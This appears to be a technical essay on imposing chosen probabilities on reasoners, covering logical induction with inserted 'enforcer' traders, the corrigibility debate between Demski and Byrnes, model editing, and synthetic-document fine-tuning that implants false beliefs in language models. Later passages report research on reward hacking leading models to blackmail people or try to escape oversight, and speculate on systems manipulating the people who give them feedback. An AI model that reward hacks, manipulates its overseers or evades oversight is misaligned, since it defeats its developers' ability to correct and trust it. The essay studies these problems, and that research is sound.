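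Another limit is that an agent can explain away evidence against an imposed belief. *JFK was not assassinated* considers an agent that gives President Kennedy's assassination a prior probability of zero. As evidence accumulates, the agent looks for other explanations and probably settles on a unique and undetectable miracle. Its predictions about the future end up almost the same as everybody else's, so the imposed belief has hardly any practical effect. Effective disbelief produces the same behaviour as real disbelief, so an agent could get around it in the same way. If the flood program acts as if heavy rain were impossible and its gauge then fills up, it will plan as if somebody had emptied a bucket into the gauge.

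*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a design that separates belief from action more explicitly. The agent learns with one model of the world and plans with a separate, edited model. The flood program could keep P(R) at 0.3 in the learning model and use 0.5 in the planning model. The builder could also choose whether the change should affect the planning model's beliefs about the causes of rain. A designer can always make the agent indifferent to some part of the world by editing the planning model. In the extreme case, deleting all the agent's goals makes it indifferent to everything, but also useless. The difficulty is finding an edit that produces the required indifference and leaves the agent good at its job.

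## Imposing probabilities on reasoners with limited computation

All the methods so far assume that the flood program knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Suppose the builder has a detailed computer model of the river that takes a week to run. Let X be the sentence "the model, run on tonight's gauge readings, ends with a breach in the levee". The program has the model's code and the readings, so it could work out whether X is true without further observation, but not before the warning is due tonight. An engineer who has watched many such runs tells the builder to give X a probability of at least 0.05.

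*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls this *logical* uncertainty. A reasoner can reduce it just by thinking for longer, whereas removing *empirical* uncertainty, such as not knowing whether it will rain, requires observation.

### Why coherence asks too much

Coherent probabilities do not allow logical uncertainty. If A implies B, then P(A) cannot be greater than P(B). The result of a computation follows from arithmetic alone, so if X is true, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a coherent program must assign both a probability of 1. If X is false, its probability must be 0. The engineer's "at least 0.05" therefore forces P(X) to be 1 if X is true, and no coherent assignment satisfies it if X is false. The builder cannot tell which case holds without running the model.

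For other sentences of arithmetic, even waiting may not help. The extension test requires the designer to rule out every logically impossible combination of truth values, and no program can do that for all sentences of arithmetic. No program can compute coherent probabilities for all of them either, because it would have to give every theorem a probability of 1 and every refutable sentence a probability of 0.

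The betting argument for coherence is also somewhat weaker here. A bookmaker who has already run the model can take money from a program that prices X at 5 cents, but this only shows that the bookmaker has done more computing. Some bets may also never pay out. Suppose the program charges 30 cents for a $1 ticket on a conjecture and 30 cents for one on its negation. A bettor who buys both for 60 cents knows that one must be a winner, but never collects if nobody proves or refutes the conjecture. If tickets pay only on proof, the argument still rules out prices that add up to more than $1, but not prices that add up to less.

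### Priors over sentences

One way to deal with this is to define coherent probabilities that no program can compute exactly, and then have the program approach them. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski proposed such a prior in 2012. It draws sentences at random, short ones more often than long ones, and builds a theory by keeping each sentence that is consistent with those already kept. If the process runs forever, the theory proves or disproves every sentence. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory.

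For example, any two of the sentences "heavy rain", "no flood" and "if heavy rain, then a flood" can be true together, but all three cannot. The process keeps the first two it draws and rejects the third, so if every order is equally likely, each sentence has probability 2/3.

A real program cannot always determine whether a sentence is consistent with the others, so it has to keep sentences provisionally and revise its estimates when it finds a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues note that Demski's algorithm is computable and coherent in the limit. They contrast it with a prior that Hutter and colleagues proposed, which Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 has no computable approximation.

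Coherence in the limit does not help much with tonight's warning. Until a program's output appears, a reasoner could be certain both that it will print 0 and that it will print 1, and still be coherent in the limit.

The designer may also want to condition such a prior on extra sentences. Garrabrant (2015), in *No Good Logical Conditional Probability*, proved that no method of doing this has all the properties one would like. He considers functions that give a probability to any sentence s on the assumption of any consistent set of sentences, and he imposes three conditions:

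1. If the assumptions prove that exactly one of several sentences is true, the probabilities of those sentences sum to 1.
2. The usual product rule holds, so P(s and r) = P(r) × P(s given r).
3. If s implies every sentence in some set, then adding that set to the assumptions never makes s less probable.

Every function that meets these conditions sometimes gives probability 1 to a sentence that the assumptions do not prove.

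The proof shows how to lower the agent's probability for s with a sequence of statements. Suppose the agent gives s even odds and learns "if s, then this coin landed heads", where the coin is fair and unrelated to s. This removes half of the probability of s, so its odds fall to 1 to 2. Ten such statements about ten coins bring the odds down to 1 to 1,024. In general, any undecided sentence can replace "this coin landed heads", and one uses either that sentence or its negation, whichever makes the odds at least halve. After infinitely many statements, s has probability 0 and its negation has probability 1, although s is consistent with all of the statements.

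It is unclear how much this matters. Garrabrant left open whether the theorem holds without the third condition, but suspected that the condition is needed. In the discussion of *No Good Logical Conditional Probability*, one reader objected that an agent need not be able to condition on such a set, since the recipe tailors the set to the agent's own probabilities and probably no program could list it. The objection seems right for a designer, who will only enter finitely many sentences or a list that a program can generate.

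### How logical induction works

Garrabrant and colleagues replace coherence with a weaker requirement that a computable reasoner can meet. They imagine a market that opens every day and has these parts:

- **Prices.** On day n the reasoner gives each sentence a price from 0 to 1, which serves as its probability. A ticket on a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true. In the algorithm they construct, only finitely many sentences have a price above 0 on any one day.
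- **A deductive process.** This is a growing list of proved sentences. On day n it might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
- **Traders.** A trader is a strategy that places orders each day in response to that day's prices and all earlier ones. It is *efficiently computable* if the time needed to work out its strategy for day n grows no faster than a polynomial in n.
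- **A valuation.** Each day, the trader's cash and tickets have a value in every world that the proved sentences have not yet ruled out. The lowest of these values shows how much the trader has put at risk.

A trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

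For example, suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one ticket a day. Until the proof appears, the trader's possible losses grow by 50 cents a day. After that, every purchase is certain to earn 50 cents, so the trader makes unlimited profit from a limited risk.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Ten tickets on A at 20 cents and ten on B at 30 cents cost $5. Once the deductive process proves "A or B", the tickets are worth at least $10 in every remaining world. Counting profit this way restores the part of the betting argument that unsettled bets had weakened.

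Orders have to change continuously with prices so that some price balances them. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader bought it at every price below 50 cents and sold it at every other price, no price would balance the orders. If the trader's orders instead shrank to nothing as the price approached 50 cents, it would not trade at 50 cents, and that price would balance the orders.

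The reasoner finds its prices by simulating the traders. It looks for prices at which they would buy only at $1 and sell only at $0, since no such trade can make a profit. To show that these prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define a continuous adjustment that raises each price by the number of tickets the traders would buy and lowers it by the number they would sell, keeping it between 0 and 1. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. The reasoner searches for an approximation to those prices that lets the traders gain at most 2^−n dollars on day n in any world, or at most $1 over all days. To cover infinitely many traders, it gives each one a budget and combines them into a single trader.

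The price of every sentence eventually converges. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee convergence. Suppose heavy rain falls on half of all days, but an agent considers only two theories, that it falls on one third of days or on two thirds. Whenever the counts of wet and dry days are equal, the theories are equally probable, and the next day moves one of them to 2/3 and the other to 1/3. This keeps happening, so the agent's probabilities never converge.

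In the limit the prices are coherent, and the reasoner learns many patterns long before it sees the proofs. Suppose each night's run of the river model ends in exactly one of the outcomes "low", "medium" and "high". Once n is large enough, the prices on day n of the three outcomes for night n will add up to almost exactly $1, even if the run takes years.

Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their algorithm is impractical. It uses resources inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. The idea is still in use. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, offers it as one way to handle logical uncertainty when an agent must guess what another program will do before it can prove anything about that program. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) uses the betting test to measure a language model's incoherence, which it defines as the largest profit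 a trader can guarantee with at most one ticket in total. It then restricts the traders to limited classes. The flood program with the overwritten number lost 20 cents on three tickets, so with a third of each ticket it would score about 0.07.

### Overwriting, conditioning and virtual evidence

The simplest way to impose the engineer's number on a logical inductor is to overwrite the price of X. This is harmless but achieves little. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a reasoner remains a logical inductor if its prices are changed on finitely many days, even if someone sets every price to 0 on day 23. But the reasoner computes the next day's prices with a fresh search, so the overwritten price need not carry over.

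Conditioning has a more lasting effect. If the reasoner divides the price of "A and B" by the price of B, the results form a logical inductor for the old theory with B added as an axiom. Before the reasoner has learned how "and" works, it might price "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent, which would make the conditional probability 1,200%, so the definition caps it at 1. But conditioning on X treats X as certain, and the engineer wanted X to have a probability of only 0.05.

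Demski suggests letting the designer enter virtual evidence about any proposition. He starts from Jeffrey's radical probabilism, which suits a reasoner that can change its mind just by thinking longer. He argues that logical uncertainty makes it harder to separate what the reasoner observes from what it concludes. If so, the designer might as well give feedback on abstract questions too, including how to think about a problem.

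If X has probability 0.01, a likelihood ratio of about 5.2 to 1 would raise it to 0.05. But a logical inductor has no step that multiplies prices by a ratio. It sets new prices by searching for a point where all the traders' orders balance, and there may be several such points. Demski says that one can always describe the change afterwards as virtual evidence, but that the ratio then comes from the result and cannot be used to predict it. The engineer's ratio will have a lasting effect on the market only if something keeps trading on it.

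### Inserting a trader

Demski's other proposals supply this. In ordinary probability theory, the agent makes predictions and the world provides evidence. Demski suggests treating predictions and evidence as one kind of object, which he calls a judgement. The judge who settles a bet is then another participant, one with unlimited money who offers $1 for every ticket on a true sentence and sells tickets on a false one at any price above zero. Other participants can instead push a price towards some value between 0 and 1, and their money can be limited.

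On this view, the deductive process is a trader that buys tickets for their own sake, like a collector. Most other traders are investors, who buy what they expect to sell for more. Some traders fall in between, buying simple sentences because they are simple. The designer may trust this preference for simplicity enough to let it influence prices, even though some of the sentences will turn out false.

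The designer's input can then be any trader. Demski calls this *complete feedback* and describes it as a simple, weak form of corrigibility, an AI system's openness to correction. He contrasts it with reinforcement learning, in which the trainer gives feedback only through rewards. A system trained this way may come to believe that whatever its trainers will reward is good, and no reward can count against this belief. A designer who can insert traders can bet against it directly. An inserted trader can also cancel out another trader by calculating its orders and placing the opposite ones.

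The reasoner will also anticipate the designer's feedback. If it predicts that the designer will soon tell it to stay still, it stays still at once. Demski therefore wants it to trust only legitimate feedback, not feedback that it obtained by manipulating people. He describes the proposal as a quick note that needs a better write-up, and he has not worked out the mathematics.

### A trader that keeps X at 0.05 or more

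One of Demski's examples is a trader that considers some proposition "at least .05" likely and spends its money to enforce that minimum. In the flood program, such a trader would buy tickets on X whenever they cost less than 5 cents.

The enforcer's orders stay continuous if it buys k × (0.05 − price) tickets. Suppose the other traders think a breach is very unlikely and want to sell ten tickets. The orders then balance at a price of 4 cents if k is 1,000, and at 4.9 cents if k is 10,000. By raising k, the designer can bring the price as close to the enforcer's 5-cent floor as they like, provided the enforcer can pay for the tickets.

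An enforcer with $10 can buy about 200 tickets at 5 cents each. Anyone who sells it a ticket receives 5 cents and owes $1 if X turns out to be true, so selling all 200 puts $190 at risk. The enforcer can therefore keep the price at 5 cents against sceptics who are willing to stake up to $190, but the price falls if they stake more.

| | Enforcer with $10 | Enforcer with unlimited money |
|---|---|---|
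| X still undecided | The price stays near 0.05 until others have sold about 200 tickets | The price never falls below 0.05 |
| The deductive process proves X | The enforcer gains up to $190, and the price goes to 1 | The enforcer gains up to 95 cents per ticket, and the price goes to 1 |
| The deductive process refutes X | The enforcer loses at most $10, and the price goes to 0 | The enforcer keeps paying 5 cents for worthless tickets |

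A reasoner that includes the enforcer with $10 in its simulation is still a logical inductor, with all the guarantees that brings. All the traders together still gain less than $1. Since the enforcer can lose at most $10, the other traders gain less than $11 in total, so none of them can exploit the market. But the guarantees don't include the floor of 0.05.

Garrabrant and colleagues use a similar buyer in one of their proofs. It starts with $1 and spends 50 cents on a ticket when the price drops below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it drops below 25 cents, and so on. If the price of an irrefutable sentence fell towards 0, the buyer would collect an unlimited number of tickets for less than $1, and in some remaining world each would be worth $1. The price must therefore stay above some positive number. That number depends on the sentence's complexity and on a constant that nobody has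 calculated, so it could be far below 0.05.

An enforcer with unlimited money can always hold the price floor, but it can also ruin the market. Once the deductive process has refuted X, anyone can sell the enforcer a ticket every day and gain 5 cents each time without risk. This is the kind of exploitation that logical induction rules out. The sellers also get rich without predicting anything well, and they can use the money to move other prices.

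Demski explains why the deductive process, treated as a trader with unlimited money, does not cause the same trouble. It pushes prices only to 0 or 1 and never reverses them, so it merely transfers money from traders who bet against the outcome it eventually settles on to those who bet on it. He expects a trader that enforces a floor to be safe with unlimited money too, but not if the deductive process also has unlimited money, because the two will sometimes disagree. There is some reason for this optimism while X is undecided, because the sellers' gains are not yet safe and they would lose 95 cents a ticket if X turned out to be true.

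One repair is to have the enforcer stop as soon as X appears on the list of refuted sentences. This works for one sentence, because the enforcer then makes only finitely many bad purchases, but it does not work for a standing rule. Suppose the builder sets a floor of 0.05 for a breach in every night's run, and the levee holds every time. A trader can sell a ticket on one night's breach, wait for the refutation, and then sell a ticket on a later night's breach that is still undecided. The trader gains 5 cents each time, forever, and never has more than 95 cents at risk. Without the floor, a logical inductor would learn to price these breaches near 0 before the runs finished, so the floor prevents the program from learning this.

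### When two enforcers conflict

Suppose a second engineer adds an enforcer with unlimited money that sells tickets on X without limit whenever they cost more than 2 cents. The first enforcer still buys without limit whenever they cost less than 5 cents, so there is no price at which both stop trading. If their money is limited, the conflict ends when one of them runs out.

Two enforcers can also conflict when they trade different sentences. The hydrologist's 0.40 for "heavy rain and a flood" and the river authority's 0.35 for a flood guarantee a bookmaker a gain of at least 5 cents. If one enforcer with unlimited money kept buying at the first price and another kept selling at the second, a trader could repeat that gain without limit.

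The designer would have to check every new enforcer against all the others and against everything the deductive process might ever prove. This is the extension test again, and no program can carry it out in general for sentences of arithmetic. Limited budgets are therefore a sensible precaution, because they cap the damage an unnoticed conflict can do.

### Will learning undo the edit?

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, doubts that inserting traders is a good way to correct an AI system. Logical induction is about beliefs, whereas he thinks corrigibility is about desires. It may be good if a designer can make a system believe that the sky is green, but this is an odd example of correcting it.

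His more serious objection is that later learning can defeat a designer's edit. A learning system constantly changes itself to reduce some measure of error, called its loss. If the edit increases the loss, learning will work against it, and the designer can only hope that the resulting changes don't bypass it. Byrnes applies this objection to a system that someone has given false beliefs about biological weapons in the hope of making it safer.

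The flood program shows how traders might get around an imposed probability. Let Y be the sentence "the run ends with the town under water". Suppose that before the edit, X has probability 0.01, and Y has probability 0.9 given X and 0.012 overall. The builder then imposes a floor of 0.05 on X. If traders with good evidence about Y hold its price at 0.012, the probability of Y given X can be at most 0.012 / 0.05 = 0.24. The program now assigns a higher probability to a breach but treats most breaches as harmless, and its warnings stay the same.

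The builder could insert another trader to keep the probability of Y given X at 0.9. That would raise the price of Y to at least 0.045. If the old price was accurate, the inserted traders would on average lose money on Y as well. The builder can block any particular way around the floor, but only by anticipating it and funding the trades that block it.

Demski replies that complete feedback does not depend on whether the system is a pure predictor or an agent with goals. Any learning system with a rich enough set of hypotheses might come to act like an agent, even if its designers didn't intend it. People also respond to a system's predictions, so its beliefs affect the world, and he regards them as a kind of decision. If a system gets feedback only on whether its predictions are true, some hypothesis may make accurate predictions that also steer people, and this feedback can't rule it out.

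These are good reasons for a designer to want influence over every belief, but an edit that goes against the evidence may still not last. To last, the edit has to be true, or the designer has to keep working to maintain it.

Byrnes makes an exception for self-fulfilling predictions. If a system expects to stand up and therefore stands up, its prediction was accurate, but a prediction that it would stay seated would have been accurate too. Suppose the river authority opens the sluice gates exactly when the flood program predicts that it will. A trader that pushes the program towards predicting "open" does not make it less accurate, so learning would not undo the trader's influence. Byrnes does not object to this kind of feedback, but he would describe it as giving the system a preference. Demski agrees that the designer can base this choice on goals, since the theory of logical induction doesn't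 determine which balancing point the reasoner should choose.

### Guarantees that nobody has proved

Nobody has yet shown what a system with complete feedback is certain to learn. Demski lists this as an open question and thinks a modified logical induction criterion will answer it. The current criterion needs modifying because it rejects any market from which a trader can make unlimited profit, and an enforcer with unlimited money may hand out such profits on purpose. He wants a weaker criterion, under which a trader that holds a price constant could count as safe, but he has not defined it.

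One result suggests that the criterion could be weakened. The informal essay *Passing Troll Bridge* considers a version of the algorithm that limits how many tickets traders can move. Prices then approach 0 and 1 so slowly that a trader can exploit the market by placing rapidly growing bets on settled sentences, which means the reasoner is no longer a logical inductor. But according to the essay, every theorem in the original paper still holds. The proofs only require that the market can't be exploited by traders whose bets stay within their lowest possible wealth plus a constant, and nearly all the traders in those proofs meet this condition.

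Demski's other open question, about legitimate feedback, is whether one design can avoid two problems. A system that distrusts feedback it considers corrupt might modify itself to ignore such feedback in future, which would be disastrous if it misjudged what is corrupt. But if it accepts all feedback, it has a reason to manipulate the people who give it.

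## Imposing beliefs on language models

A logical inductor keeps a price for every sentence, so a designer can see the price that an inserted trader has changed. A language model has no such list of prices. It is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. Suppose the builder replaces the flood program with a language model that reads weather bulletins and writes warnings. Before imposing the meteorologist's probability of one half, the builder has to decide what counts as the model's probability for heavy rain.

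### Token probabilities, stated confidence and choices

The builder could ask the model whether heavy rain will fall and read off the probability it assigns to the token "Yes". They could ask it to state the probability as a percentage. Or they could observe its choices, such as whether it orders an evacuation at a given cost, and infer what probability would justify them.

These measures can disagree. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, give an example about Beyoncé's latest album. A model can express 80% confidence that the album is *Cowboy Carter* by giving that title a token probability of 0.8, or by giving it a token probability of 1 and then adding that it is 80% sure. If a designer raises the token probability to 0.95, the model may still write "80%". The designer can't just pick one measure, because nobody knows which one reflects what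 the model has learned. Developers usually train a model on human ratings of its answers before releasing it. This encourages the model to express uncertainty in words, or to leave it out, and can make its token probabilities less reliable.

Token probabilities also depend on wording. A model that predicts a storm may divide the probability among "storm", "downpour" and "heavy rain", so none looks likely.

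*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares beliefs read from inside a language model with the beliefs the model states during games against an opponent. In the early rounds, the internal beliefs follow Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones. The updates get worse over longer games.

Language models learn from text by many authors, so some researchers regard them as simulators of different speakers, without a single set of beliefs. Hase and colleagues point out that it is then unclear whose beliefs an edit changes, and that an edit might fail in a new context because the model is simulating a different speaker.

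One response is to rely on many related answers instead of one number. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) scores a belief by how consistently the model answers neighbouring questions correctly. For the flood system, the choices matter most because they determine whether anybody gets a warning.

### Fixing how often a feature appears in text

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, apply minimum-KL updating to a language model. Each world is a text of limited length, and the original model supplies the reference distribution. The designer chooses *features*, functions that assign each text a number, and fixes their averages. For example, one feature might be 1 for texts about sports and 0 for all others. Setting its average to 1 requires every text to be about sports. Setting an average of 0.5 for "mentions a female character" constrains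 the collection as a whole, so no single text can satisfy or violate the condition.

The closest distribution to the original multiplies the probability of each text by an exponential weight, as in the flood example with two constraints. Khalifa and colleagues reach it in three steps:

1. Draw many texts from the original model.
2. Search for the weights that give the reweighted sample the required averages.
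3. Train a copy of the model to produce each text about as often as the weighted formula requires.

The third step is necessary because the formula only compares complete texts, whereas a language model has to write one token at a time. During this training, a text gets more weight if it is more likely under the target than under the model that supplied it. Once the copy is closer to the target than the supplier is, the copy supplies the texts instead, which speeds up the training.

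The main experiments used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, after further training on Wikipedia biographies:

| Constraint | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| Four professions at once: science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| – art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| – business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| – sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |
| Scientists only, half of them women: science | 1.2% | 100% | 74.7% |
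| – women | 7.4% | 50% | 28.8% |

With a single yes-or-no feature, the target is an ordinary Jeffrey update. Raising the probability that a biography is about a woman from 7.4% to 50% requires multiplying the odds by 12.5. The trained model multiplied them by about 7.3. The formula is exact, so the shortfall comes mainly from the training, which Khalifa and colleagues describe as the hard part.

Staying close to the original model keeps the writing varied. When Khalifa and colleagues asked for "very positive" texts, a competing method produced the same sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism, 4,418 times in 10,000 samples. That method maximises a reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. In theory this also gives an exponential formula, which multiplies each text's probability by exp(reward/β). But the designer chooses β and can't directly set how often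 the desired texts appear.

More recent work also sets a strength. *Logit Grafting* takes the change in a small model's token scores from its final training and adds it to a larger model's scores as the larger model writes. This is again an exponential reweighting and the unique optimum of a reward with a KL penalty. The method changes only 4–13% of the tokens.

How often a model writes about something is different from how common or likely it believes that thing to be. A model that writes half its biographies about women may correctly give a much lower figure when asked what share of Wikipedia's biographies are about women. Similarly, a model could mention heavy rain in half its bulletins without expecting rain tonight.

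The two are closer if the builder constrains the answers to a single question. If the model answers "Yes" half the time when asked about heavy rain tonight, its token probability for that question is 0.5. But the constraint does not fix its answer to a separate question about floods. Minimum-KL updating preserves the connection between rain and floods within each text the model might write, and a text that contains only "Yes" has no such connection.

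### Editing a fact in the weights

*Model editing* changes a trained model's answer to a particular prompt. A designer might change the completion of "The Space Needle is in" from "Seattle" to "London". Most methods do this by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

When one of a model's beliefs is edited, it is often unclear which others should change. Hase and colleagues consider a model that learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else, so the edit specifies only some of the model's new beliefs and can be extended in many ways. To get definite right answers, they built an artificial world from Wikidata, a public database of facts. This world contains 100,000 facts in sentences such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". Some facts make others more probable. For instance, people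 who studied at a school of architecture are more likely to be architects.

The correct probabilities come from an ideal Bayesian agent that reads the same sentences. It counts how often each person appears with each school and how often people from each school have each occupation. It then calculates the probability that a person has each occupation by averaging over the schools, as the flood program averages over rain and no rain.

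For an edit, the agent treats the new sentence as an observation it has seen up to 1,000 times. This changes the probability of the person's school, which in turn changes the probability of their occupation.

Hase and colleagues trained a small language model with 83 million parameters on about a billion tokens of this text, until it had memorised more than 90% of the facts. They then made edits by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples, and compared its answers with the agent's. The test set had 5,000 cases. The table covers those in which the edit should also change the answer to a related question:

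| Question | Correct before the edit | Correct after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| A related fact about the same person | 97% | 1% |
| The same kind of fact about someone else | 91% | 90% |

The edited model nearly always gave the new school but hardly ever the occupation that should have followed. In one case, an edit changed a woman's education to San Salvador University, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but it didn't. On related facts, the average gap between the model's probabilities and the agent's rose from 0.34 to 0.59. The builder made the same mistake by overwriting P(R) and leaving the rest of the flood table unchanged.

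The model also failed simple logical tests. It gave a high probability to the edited statement, but not to the claim that the statement is true. Part of this failure predated the edits, because the model had memorised sentences with "true", "not" and "or" without learning what these words mean. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a larger model would respond to the same edits, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge, but it does show that changing an answer is much easier than changing a belief.

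Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, tested ten larger models (roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters). They used ROME and MEND, which edit the weights, and IKE, which only puts the new fact in the prompt. A typical edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian. They then compared the models' token probabilities with how often the models gave the new answers.

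ROME and IKE usually made the models give the new answer, while MEND sometimes failed. When Hasegawa and colleagues reworded the question, successful edits tended to leave the models underconfident, meaning they gave the new answer more often than their token probabilities implied. They think this is because an edit counts as a success as soon as the new token is the most probable one, and nothing pushes its probability higher. Training on human ratings pushes models toward overconfidence, and the two effects sometimes cancel out.

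The standard methods aim to rank an answer first without targeting a specific probability for it. This is a serious limitation for a designer who wants a particular probability.

### Fine-tuning on synthetic documents

A designer can also fine-tune a model on many invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, in which the chosen claim is true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this method with prompting and with AlphaEdit, which edits weights directly. They implanted 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. The claims fell into four groups:

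- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group
- plausible but false events from before that date, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to a rival league in 2022
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

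For each claim, another model first wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. This account settles some questions that the claim leaves open. For example, if gravity follows an inverse cube law, a year might have a different length, or some mechanism might keep it the same. The designer thus uses prose to choose among the extensions. Slocum and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 40,000 documents based on the account, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model would not bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. For the prompting method, they wrote 20 persuasive prompts per claim and kept the best.

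Researchers tested whether implanted claims affected a model's answers on related tasks. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The tasks included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models given the claims through prompting or synthetic documents passed most of these tests, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed.

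The two successful methods differed under questioning. Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The prompted model often gave up the claim, while the fine-tuned model usually defended it and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Longer reasoning made little difference.

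Egregious claims were less stable. The model that was taught the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

Slocum and colleagues also used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to look for beliefs inside the model. A standard probe, trained on ordinary true and false statements, classified most implanted claims as true, whether they came from prompts or documents. A stricter probe, trained to tell implanted falsehoods from truths, detected most of them. Among the most plausible claims implanted through documents, it missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting an implanted claim does not prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probe could be detecting some other trace of the synthetic documents,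 such as their frequent expressions of surprise.

These results are much better than those for earlier editing methods, but they concern claims that the documents present as true. They do not show whether documents could make a model assign heavy rain a probability of one half. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that checking an implanted belief is no easier than checking any other belief of a model. The model may still be playing a role, or may hold the belief only in some contexts.

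Fine-tuning can also damage other beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) find in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that models fine-tuned on a single false claim get worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a river that does not exist. Standard tests of knowledge and mathematics do not detect this damage.

Their alternative needs only one round of fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact in a marked field at the start of the prompt. A designer can then put a new fact in that field. The method combines a general change to the weights with specific information in the prompt.

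Sutradhar and Roger count an answer as showing belief only if it relies on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new facts, the share of such answers was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Part of this rise has little to do with belief, because the original model often answered in line with the stated fact but named the prompt as its source. The trained model kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones.

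The new beliefs were weaker than those from separate fine-tuning when a user told the model twice that it was wrong. Sutradhar and Roger further reduced references to the prompt by rewarding the model for omitting them. They warn that this makes the measure harder to trust, since a model can learn to stop mentioning its source without believing the fact more firmly.

### When later training does not follow the belief

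An implanted belief can pass these tests and still fail to guide what the model learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to reward hack can become broadly misaligned and, for example, blackmail people or try to escape oversight. A known remedy is to say in the training prompts that reward hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to reward hack, but its other behaviour stays much the same.

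Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by training a belief into the model's weights. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents in which reward hacking helps developers find weaknesses and is compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke more favourably about reward hacking, defended this view in debate and judged its own hacks less harshly. Next, they trained it on 103 coding problems whose incorrect tests it could pass by cheating.

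The documents did not protect the model from misalignment. On a misalignment score from 0 to 1, the four runs with documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five runs with neither documents nor a special prompt ended between 0.25 and 0.36. Adding the sentence to the prompt kept misalignment close to the level in models that never learned to cheat.

In a further experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did have the intended effect, and models that learned to hack then adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can add a new association but have unpredictable effects when they must override an old one. In both experiments, the model appeared to hold the intended belief before the later training began.

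This failure differs from the one Byrnes predicted, in which learning works around an edit because the edit increases the model's errors. Here the designer wanted to change what the model infers from its own cheating. The model's answers to questions about cheating changed, but the inference apparently did not. A designer who expects to keep training a model should therefore test the belief by training a copy of the model as well as by asking it questions.

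### Learning from evidence in the prompt

Other researchers test how a model responds to evidence in its prompt, without changing its weights. Their results show whether the model's beliefs are consistent with each other, but not whether an edit to the weights would spread correctly to related beliefs.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) used token probabilities in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". They used separate copies of the model to measure the odds of Shakespeare against Austen before the evidence, the same odds after it, and the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the favourite is Shakespeare than if it is Austen. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the evidence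 should equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and the actual changes, both on a logarithmic scale. They calculated it from 6,460 combinations of authors or other alternatives, evidence and previous conversation. A correlation shows whether stronger evidence moves the model further, but not whether it moves the model far enough. For that, they also report the slope, which should be 1:

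| Model | Parameters (billions) | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Falcon 3 | 10.3 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Larger models generally did better, but all of them changed their odds too little. In the flood example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3 should raise the probability of heavy rain from 0.3 to 0.5. A model with a slope of 0.48 would raise it only to about 0.39. A builder could not rely on such a model to treat a likelihood ratio as virtual evidence.

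Imran and colleagues tested only models that had not been trained on human ratings and had at most 15 billion parameters. They also say it is unclear whether token probabilities reflect the beliefs on which a model would act. Their result may therefore not apply to the models people now use.

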